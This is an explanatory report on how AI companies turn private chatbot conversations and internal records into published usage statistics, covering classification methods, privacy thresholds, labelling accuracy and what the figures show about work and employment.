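# AI companies' internal data as public evidence of AI's effects, and how it is shared

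## What only an AI developer can see

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They hold internal data that nobody else has on what people ask of the models, how often that use goes wrong, and how AI is changing the labs' own hiring and research. Until 2025, very little of this data left the companies in any form. Some labs now publish figures from it regularly, and much of what the public knows about how people use AI comes from those figures.

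Outsiders can collect and count many of the posts, comments and videos on social media, but chatbot conversations are private. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, illustrated the difference with Tide Pods, the laundry capsules that some children ate in a craze to which TikTok contributed. Few people had foreseen the craze, but researchers and journalists could watch it happen and raise the alarm, and health officials could respond. If a chatbot gave many people equally dangerous advice, each of them would see just their own conversation, and only the company could see how many others had received the same advice.

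Even public data can be hard to get. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cited a survey in which 60% of independent technology researchers faced significant barriers to the data they needed. European Union law requires large platforms to make it easier for researchers to access public data, and the European Commission has published a preliminary finding on how Meta and TikTok carry out that duty, as Scott noted at Tech Policy Press. A rule about public data does not give researchers access to private conversations.

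### The records a developer holds

The most obvious record is the conversation: what the user typed, what the model answered, and any images or files they exchanged. A lab holds these records for all its users, so it can count how often people use its model for a given task. Studies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 found that coding made up 4.2% of use for ChatGPT and 36.9% for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as The Information reported. But each lab studied only its own customers. Programmers may well prefer to use OpenAI's models through its coding assistant Codex or through other companies' apps, in which case the ChatGPT figure would hardly include them. Even the full text of a conversation doesn't establish what the user intended. Nicholas gives the example of a user who wants an email asking for an overdue payment. The email could be the start of a scam or an awkward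 message to an associate, and neither the company nor anyone else can tell which from the log.

Besides conversations, AI developers hold account and commercial records, which show a person's plan, their region and how often they return. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used these records to follow people on individual plans, free and paid, over time. It found that they came to use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks. Detecting such a change requires records that link an account's activity across months.

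Labs also keep records of the misuse and harm they detect. Nicholas reviewed the privacy policies of five major chatbots in 2024 and found that all five companies were monitoring for breaches of their usage rules. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups studied Claude conversations, and Anthropic reported that some of the resulting categories consisted of people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Such records cover only what the company's methods caught, so they can't be used to count what those methods missed.

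An AI developer also has records of its own staff and output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Outsiders can compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, but these measure what a model can do, not how much faster a lab works because of it. The 80% figure covers only who wrote the code, and people at Anthropic still mostly chose what the code was for.

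Finally, a lab has results from models that it has not released. Companies often start using a model internally, which is called internal deployment, before the public can try it. *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of how often coding sessions succeeded with each of several models, with a separate entry for Mythos Preview's period of internal access. During such a period, outsiders may not know that the model exists. A lab also has records from training, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, before the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend going back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the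 frontier* and said that labs rarely share this kind of data.

### How a record becomes a figure

Labs publish almost none of this data in raw form. They usually release aggregates (counts, shares or category summaries) without the individual conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) is typical, and covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. The activities come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

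Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT for a worksheet on fractions. A classifier, a model that assigns each conversation to a category, files the exchange under preparing instructional materials, which adds one to the count for that activity in the teacher's country. Readers of the release see the activity's share of conversations but not the worksheet. Anthropic does the same job with Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues designed so that no human reviewer needs to read the raw conversations.

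Classifiers make mistakes that readers cannot catch without seeing the conversations. The results also depend on the choice of categories, so two labs with identical users could publish figures that look different. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of three companies' usage studies. OpenAI and Microsoft each had a model pick the best fit among fairly broad O*NET categories that several occupations share. Anthropic had Claude place each conversation in a hierarchy of narrower O*NET tasks, which its own researchers had grouped.

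Chat is also a shrinking part of what there is to record, as more work goes to agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's engineers went from copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot to handing over hours of work to agents that run code themselves. A person may give only one instruction in such a session, so a lab learns about it largely from telemetry, the automatic records of a system's activity, such as how long a session lasted, which actions the agent took, and how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) it used. Telemetry can show that an agent worked for two hours, but not whether the work was any good. For Anthropic's chart of coding sessions, Claude itself made that judgement.

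### What outsiders have instead

Outsiders can survey people about how they use AI, but the answers reflect what people remember and think important, which may not match what they do. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, its coding agent, yet the scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher among the activities that matter to results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). These findings are compatible, but someone who had only the survey would guess wrong about how scientists use Claude, because it measures how much they value a task and not how often they bring it to Claude.

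Surveys on how much AI helps have a further weakness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a survey on how Anthropic's models were helping with work, which Anthropic had cited in a risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Outsiders running a survey would face the same difficulties and know less about whom to ask.

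Official statistics have large samples and known methods, but they come late. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in early 2026 that employment statistics in the UK and the US showed little sign of any impact from AI. One expert it quoted warned that economic statistics describe the situation some months ago, and that much of the progress in software engineering had happened since then. Employment statistics also count jobs, so a statistician can see from them that fewer junior programmers are in work, but not what anyone asked an AI to do.

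That leaves conversations that people have agreed to make available. The best-known collection is WildChat. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built it by putting two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and requiring users to accept that their data might be published. The extended version runs from April 2023 to July 2025. It is large, but narrower questions leave far fewer conversations to study. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, had 37,845 for the whole country over the whole period. Anthropic found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, unlike the traffic on Claude. *ShareChat* (2025) criticises datasets of this type for putting every model behind one generic interface, without the tools that shape how people use the real products.

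ShareChat collects conversations that users of five products chose to share publicly. The version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined contains 129,584 conversations, of which 94,086 came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. Presumably, people share the exchanges they find funny or impressive and keep the rest private.

Other researchers get conversations directly from users through data donation, in which users consent to share a copy of their own conversation history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European privacy law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated 138,000 conversations, some going back to December 2022. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) relied on a commercial data provider that paid participants for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. Unlike scattered conversations, whole histories show how a person's habits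 change. The drawback is that donors are a small group of volunteers who may not be typical users. Of the 300 donors, 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information.

Outside researchers who pool existing datasets still have far fewer conversations to study than AI developers do. The AI Observatory, built by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, combines seven datasets into 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users between 2023 and 2025, according to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have each based a single study on about a million conversations.

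One advantage of small public datasets is that anyone can read them and study whatever they like. *AI Fiction in the Wild* used WildChat to study people writing fiction with chatbots, and observed that the companies' recent usage reports did not mention erotic or pornographic content. Without the public dataset, a reader of those reports would have had little reason to notice the omission.

### From calls for access to regular releases

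Researchers pressed for more access in 2024. In March, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed legal and technical protections for outsiders who probe AI systems for faults. These protections would have made it easier to test the models, but not to learn how people use them. To study use, the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics proposed data donation. Nicholas's report in August set out three routes: donation, company reports with summary statistics, and direct access to chat logs under privacy safeguards. At that point, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or released meaningful figures on overall patterns of use.

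The companies mostly published their own summaries, the option that left them the most control. Regular reports began in 2025. In September of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic released large studies of ChatGPT and Claude on the same day. Nolan (2025) called them "dueling" studies in *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge*.

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic launched The Anthropic Institute, a part of the company meant to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its models. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute, which combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic justified the institute by citing its "access to information that only the builders of frontier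 AI systems possess" and promised to report candidly (Anthropic, 2026).

The Institute's agenda followed on May 7. In it, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed and more frequent usage data through the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of releases on AI and work. It also promised labour market signals to give early warning of disruption, including a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their jobs, and more information on how far AI tools had sped up work at Anthropic itself. Anthropic also asked what telemetry would be needed to measure the overall speed of AI research and development, and whether such measures could warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

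Anthropic wrote in the agenda that the Institute may lead the company to share data it otherwise would not. The agenda commits Anthropic to making an effort, but does not oblige it to publish results it would rather keep private.

Releases have become more frequent since then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company said it aimed to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). A study of Anthropic's workforce followed in October.

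### Three questions about the figures

Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what the companies report. Even an honest lab can publish a wrong number because its classifier mislabeled conversations or because its customers differ from other companies' customers.

Releasing conversation data could hurt users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a conversation can reveal far more about someone's health than a diagnosis, such as that a person's HIV infection came from drug use. Release could also hurt the companies by helping others build competing models. Nicholas recalls that researchers at Berkeley trained a rival to OpenAI's model for about $300, using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

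In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw performance results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without seeing the evidence.

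## How private conversations are turned into published statistics

To produce statistics from private conversations, a lab needs a set of categories and a way to assign each conversation to one. Anthropic Insights derives its categories from the data by grouping similar conversations. For studies of work, AI companies have also sorted conversations into existing categories from the O*NET database of occupations. Both methods use a model to read the conversations, so the figures depend on what the lab asked the model and which conversations the lab gave it.

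### Anthropic Insights, stage by stage

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published the instructions that their system, Clio, gives its models, along with worked examples from the public dataset WildChat. In one, a user asks which of several issues the colonists did not have with England.

First, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the exchange and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants overall. The answer can be at most two sentences long, and the instructions prohibit names, places and all other proper nouns. For the exchange about the colonists, the model wrote that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies and their relationship with England, naming the country despite the instructions. The description also left out the "(1 Point)" at the end of the original question, a sign that it came from a test or homework.

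Next, another model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, much as neighbouring towns have similar latitudes and longitudes. A request for help with a broken dishwasher gets numbers close to those for a request about a washing machine that won't drain, even though the two have few words in common.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places k centre points among the descriptions and assigns each description to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Every description ends up in exactly one group, even if it is not close to any centre. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations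 form a continuum rather than well-separated clusters, so some boundaries are arbitrary. They keep the values of k secret because people planning coordinated misuse could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

The system then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the rule about accounts, one heavy user's conversations could make up a whole group.

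A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, names the groups that remain. For each group, it receives 50 randomly chosen descriptions from inside and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the name distinguishes the group from its neighbours. In a group of 2,000 conversations, the name would be based on 2.5% of the members. Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings. The conversation about the colonists went into a group for multiple-choice questions on history and politics, then into one for multiple-choice questions on any subject. Its top-level heading was help with academic writing, research and educational content, which does not show that the user wanted a quiz answer.

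Finally, Claude rates each name and description for privacy from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it contains nothing specific). A 3 is acceptable and means the details might narrow the person down to a few thousand people. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got private details past all these layers by planting conversations in the data of a local copy of the system.

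Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first reading. Anthropic's safety staff also use the system to look for misuse. For that work, the minimum group sizes and the privacy rating are switched off, so the company can see rarer uses than it can publish, and staff can trace the results back to accounts.

### How a minimum group size hides a use

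Suppose an analyst runs 10,000 conversations through the system with a minimum of 50 conversations per group, and 30 of them (0.3%) are about fighting an eviction. If k-means puts all 30 in their own group, the system drops it for being too small. K-means might instead put them with other questions about renting, in a group whose name doesn't mention eviction. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the system may also merge groups that are too small, so some published categories combine different activities. In each case, the results have no category for evictions, and a reader can't tell whether 0.3% of the conversations were about them or none were.

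The figure of 50 is only an illustration, which Annamalai and colleagues also use. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the real minimum.

Conversations about evictions would appear in the published statistics if the sample were larger. With a minimum of 50 conversations, the smallest share that can appear is 0.5% in a sample of 10,000, 0.02% in a sample of 250,000 (roughly the size of each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers) and 0.005% in a sample of a million. A use that makes up 0.3% of conversations reaches the minimum in a sample of about 16,700. In a sample of a million, it would account for 3,000 conversations, but they would still be left out if a handful of accounts had written them all.

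More detailed breakdowns leave out more results, because the minimum also applies to each combination of two categories. A use with 400 conversations spread evenly over ten languages would be reported as a whole, but each language would have only 40 conversations and be left out of the breakdown. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies to protect privacy. If the minimum in the example rose from 50 to 500, the eviction conversations would appear in the results only if the sample had about 167,000 conversations.

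### Sorting conversations into O*NET categories

O*NET divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. It groups these tasks into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 332 Intermediate Work Activities (IWAs), and then into 41 generalized work activities. Each task belongs to a particular job, but many jobs share an IWA such as editing written materials. Researchers can combine O*NET with official figures on wages and employment, which they couldn't easily do with a lab's own categories.

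Anthropic's first study of this kind, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), used Clio to match over four million Claude conversations to individual O*NET tasks. Claude worked down a hierarchy of tasks so that it didn't have to compare each conversation with thousands of them, but a wrong choice near the top rules out the right task further down.

Microsoft researchers used a slower method in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). They had OpenAI's model GPT-4o summarise the user's goal and the chatbot's action separately. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the chatbot's action is to advise on the use of technology. The researchers ranked all 332 IWAs by how closely their embeddings matched each summary. GPT-4o then worked down each ranking, 20 IWAs at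 a time, and decided which ones applied. On average, about three fitted the user's goal and six fitted the chatbot's action. In 40% of conversations the goal and the action had no IWA in common, so charts of user goals and chatbot actions can look quite different even when they describe the same conversations.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI with a Harvard economist, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues also used IWAs. The table below follows the comparison of the three companies in *Where can AI be used?*, but corrects its statement that Microsoft chose the best-fitting IWA. Tomlinson and colleagues counted every IWA that applied.

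| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 1 million | about 200,000 | about 1 million |
| Classifying model | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
| How a conversation is sorted | into a three-level hierarchy of O*NET tasks | under every IWA that applies | under the best-fitting IWA |
| Level of reporting | tasks, with their occupations and skills | IWAs, then occupations | the 41 generalized activities, plus 24 categories of OpenAI's own |

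Sources differ on the size of OpenAI's sample. *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's announcement of its study, gives 1.5 million conversations, while Grounding Page, a website that summarises the study, gives about 1.1 million, sampled between May 2024 and July 2025. Microsoft's sample of 200,000 conversations combines 100,000 chosen at random with another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft used the random half to calculate how common each activity is.

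Differences in sample size can matter less than mistakes in labelling. If a category makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will usually get within about 0.06 percentage points of that, and a sample of a million within 0.02. Labelling mistakes can easily cause larger errors, and collecting more conversations doesn't reduce them.

A very large sample allows finer detail. Google's ATLAS study, introduced in July 2026, clusters interactions and then matches them to O*NET tasks and other categories. It drew on 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April, according to PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs*, and 143 languages had enough use to meet its privacy thresholds.

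O*NET's faults affect all these studies. One of its tasks is to "acquire, distribute, and store supplies", so a conversation purely about storage also counts towards buying and delivery. *Where can AI be used?* also shows that O*NET puts similar activities in distant branches. Inspecting equipment to make sure it works falls under inspection, but taking equipment apart to inspect it for faults falls under handling and moving objects. A chart of the 41 generalized activities would count these in different bars. And because O*NET describes American jobs, it leaves out unpaid work such as housework or volunteering.

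Microsoft's scores for occupations also depend on a threshold, though not to protect privacy. An intermediate work activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, the equivalent of 50 whole conversations in the random sample. When Tomlinson and colleagues varied this threshold, the scores changed a great deal but the order of the occupations stayed largely the same. A claim that one job is more exposed to AI than another is therefore more reliable than any single score.

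### How well the labels match human judgement

Anthropic's researchers checked Insights by hand. They compared 200 conversations with Claude's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude had left some topics out. They also reviewed 5,904 placements of conversations into 183 groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

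To test Insights on conversations whose topics were already known, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics. Insights assigned 94% of them to the right topic, but only 84% of a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects. They believe this was partly because Claude was evasive both when writing those conversations and when sorting them. Conversations that Claude wrote to illustrate a single topic are probably easier for it to sort than real ones.

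Three Microsoft researchers independently labelled 195 conversations, choosing from 20 candidate IWAs for the user's goal and 20 for the chatbot's action. They used 95 conversations to improve the instructions and kept 100 for the final test. The researchers and the model agreed on well over 90% of the decisions. High agreement is easy to reach on this task, because nearly every IWA is wrong for any given conversation and two judges who rejected them all would agree perfectly.

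A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of 0 means the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Tomlinson and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between a person and the model.

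Suppose that each judge accepts 5% of the candidates. The person and the model would then agree on 90.5% of decisions by chance alone (0.05² + 0.95²), and on 94.3% with a kappa of 0.40. But the person would accept only 43% of the IWAs that the model had accepted. For two people, with a kappa of 0.51, the figure would be 53%.

The model did somewhat worse than a person, but people also often disagreed with each other. Tomlinson and colleagues blame the unclear boundaries between IWAs, since there is often a convincing argument both for and against applying one. All the candidates in their test came from the 100 IWAs ranked closest to the model's own summary, so the test could not detect a match ranked lower.

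OpenAI tested its classifiers on WildChat, which its researchers could read without opening private conversations. A critical blog post by Thoughtful Technologist, *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the test covered just 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed. Tomlinson and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 between OpenAI's two annotators on a task similar to their own. When people agree so little, there is hardly a correct answer to compare the model's answer with. Reporting results by the 41 generalized work activities helps somewhat, because confusing two intermediate work activities does no harm if both belong to the same generalized activity.

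Anthropic's 96% and Microsoft's 0.40 come from different tests, so they don't establish that Anthropic's labels are better. Anthropic's reviewers judged whether a description Claude had already written was acceptable, and several different descriptions of the same conversation could have passed. Microsoft's annotators chose their own labels, which were then compared with the model's. Anthropic's reviewers would probably have agreed with Claude less often if they had written and sorted their own descriptions without seeing Claude's.

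Agreement seems to be worse for questions about more than a conversation's topic. Microsoft also had a model judge whether the AI had completed the user's task. In a later test on WildChat, the kappas between people and that model were 0.29 and 0.12, and the kappa between people was only 0.25. Anthropic warns that its accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic, and that nobody should cite them to support findings about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

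For coding agents, labs can check some labels without human judges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model sorted each session into one of nine kinds of work, and the researchers compared these labels with telemetry on whether the session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes. This is good evidence for that label, because the telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Telemetry can't check a label such as planning in this way, because planning leaves no comparable trace.

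### Choices that change the result

Insights produces an answer to the researcher's question for every conversation, even those with nothing relevant in them. In Anthropic's hypothetical example of a study of attitudes to running, Claude may infer from a request for book recommendations that the person prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. A researcher can avoid this by allowing "not applicable" as an answer or by first selecting the conversations that mention running. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

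The instructions for naming groups tell Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". This matters most for estimates of how often use goes wrong, but it can make any category sound worse than the typical conversation in it.

A badly worded question is hard to notice when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's researchers refine a question over several weeks. The outside researchers in the pilot couldn't do this because each new attempt on Claude data would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, but Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

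Every study also leaves some users out. The published Insights results from 2024 and the 2026 pilot covered individual subscribers and free users, but not customers on Anthropic's business plans or companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface. The pilot's Claude Code study was further limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Microsoft's study covered only US conversations with a free chatbot, from January to September 2024.

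The sampling method can change the statistics even when the users are the same. Tamkin and colleagues drew some samples by picking conversations at random, and others by picking Claude's replies at random and then taking the conversations that contained them. Under the second method, a conversation with 20 replies is about ten times as likely to be selected as one with two. If half of all conversations had 20 replies and the rest had two, the long ones would make up about half of a sample drawn by conversation but about 91% of one drawn by reply. The researchers picked conversations for their chart of the most common uses and replies for their comparison of languages, so the two results are not directly comparable.

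Companies must also decide how to count a conversation that belongs in several categories. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, but Insights places each in a single group. Suppose 150 of 1,000 conversations are only about drafting emails, and another 100 involve both emails and debugging code. If all 100 go under debugging, emails make up 15% of use. Microsoft's researchers divide each conversation equally among the categories that fit, which would give 20%. Counting every conversation that involves an email would give 25%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which rule was used could mistake the difference for a change in behaviour.

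Some distinctions don't fit fixed categories. OpenAI's study separates work from other use, and Thoughtful Technologist asks which category applies to someone learning to program in Python, perhaps for a career change and perhaps out of interest.

Two runs of Insights produce different groups even with the same data and question, so a small difference in size between two groups may be due to chance. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for finding out what each category contains. However, someone must think of fixed categories in advance. In 2024, Insights found a group of people who had Claude run their tabletop role-playing games, a use that categories based on a database of occupations would probably have missed.

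## What usage data shows about work, and how it compares with outside evidence

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a large study of chatbot use in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since turned theirs into regular series. Both series show people using AI for a wider range of tasks. They are less reliable for showing which occupations use AI most, because a lab usually sees what someone asks for but not their job. Surveys and donated conversations fill part of this gap but have their own weaknesses.

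### Work is a shrinking share of ChatGPT use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025) that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and writing was the most common use at work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says 70% of ChatGPT Use is Non-Work Related*.

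OpenAI now releases these statistics as a dataset that anyone may reuse. The latest version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), came out on October 26 and draws on a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. Between July 2024 and September 2026, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, and writing requests fell from 34.1% to 21.4% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Practical guidance has been the largest topic since March 2025. It now accounts for 28.1% of messages, while help with coding has fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026).

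These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because OpenAI has since enlarged its sample from 300,000 messages a month and recalculated the earlier months. In the new series, non-work use rose by 19 percentage points, from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the 67.8% with the "more than 70%" from the 2025 study would wrongly suggest that work use had recovered. OpenAI also adds random noise to every figure to protect privacy, and adds more to the months since July 2026 than to earlier ones, so small recent changes in small countries may be only noise.

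The October release breaks down use by work activity and country for seven quarters from the start of 2025. OpenAI suggests matching this breakdown to other economic indicators. Work use became less concentrated over that time. The top ten activities' share of work messages, averaged over the 74 countries that OpenAI could track throughout, fell from 56.0% to 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Among O*NET's broadest categories, Americans most often wanted help with making decisions and solving problems (21.6% of their work messages in the first quarter of 2026), followed by thinking creatively (15.6%). Over the preceding year, requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages, while working with computers, the category that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. In Germany, that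 category fell from 12.7% to 8.4%.

People have more likely moved their programming to tools that Signals doesn't cover than lost interest in programming with AI. Signals leaves out Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI says in its documentation that the data probably understate business use. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that organisations were moving from ChatGPT to agents. A programmer who switches to Codex disappears from the Signals data, even if they now use OpenAI's models for more of their work.

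### How a share can fall while use grows

Suppose coding falls from 36% to 30% of use while total use doubles. If people sent 100 million messages in the first period, 36 million of them were about coding. In the second period they sent 200 million, of which 60 million were about coding. Coding use has risen by two thirds, although its share has fallen. In general:

growth in a use = (new share ÷ old share) × growth in the total

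Here that is (30 ÷ 36) × 2, or about 1.67. For ChatGPT, work's share of messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over 27 months, so the number of work messages rose if the total grew by more than about 60%. *Bowling with ChatGPT* notes that in the 2025 study, work use was still growing, but other use was growing faster.

The share of messages about work can also change without anyone changing their habits. In September 2026, about a quarter of messages on ChatGPT's free plan were about work. If established users keep sending 100 messages, 52 of them about work, and new users on the free plan add 200, 50 of them about work, the work share falls from 52% to 34%. That is almost as far as it fell in OpenAI's data, even though the number of work messages has nearly doubled, from 52 to 102.

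Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by following the same accounts over time. OpenAI did this in its June 2026 study of adoption and found that people came to use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks. That fits the arrival of new users better than office workers gradually leaving, although the study was not designed to explain why work's share fell.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index has added

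The first Economic Index study, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues in early 2025, matched Claude conversations to occupational tasks. For its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude answer questions about transcripts from November 2025, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), built on the same measures using data from February 5 to 12.

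That March sample held a million conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that use had spread across more tasks but become simpler, and that people who had used Claude for longer got better results. Practice may well explain this, but people who get poor results are also more likely to give up, which would make the remaining long-term users look skilled even if nobody had learned anything.

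In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which shows how much usage varies by date. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have made tax advice look much more common than it usually is.

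The June report also classifies conversations by their main output, such as a document or an explanation. It covers chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Explanations were the most common output at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. In September 2025, Anthropic had put coding at 36.9% of Claude use, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The older figure was based on tasks, and a conversation about a coding task, such as fixing a bug, may produce only an explanation. The June breakdown also excludes Claude Code, where much of the coding now happens.

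Agents make it harder to measure how much people use AI. When people write a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Measured by messages, the chat user has used AI 13 times as much, even though both people end up with an article and the Claude Code user left far more of the work to Claude. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale and found it 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from people asking for different things.

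### Observed exposure and unemployment

In March 2026, Anthropic also combined its usage data with employment statistics to look for effects on jobs. It introduced a measure, observed exposure, that estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. The calculation starts from task ratings in a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. *GPTs are GPTs* rates a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

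Anthropic counts a task as covered if it is feasible according to these ratings and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. A task that people hand over completely gets full weight, and one they do together with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages these weights across a job's tasks, based on how much time workers spend on each. For example, if workers spend half their time on a task that Claude fully automates, 30% on a task they share with Claude, and 20% on a task for which nobody uses Claude, the job's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

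Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, scored zero because their tasks appeared too rarely to reach the minimum. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%.

Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to test whether exposure to AI had led to job losses. It compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Workers in exposed jobs had not become noticeably more likely to be unemployed. The gap in unemployment between the groups had widened very slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

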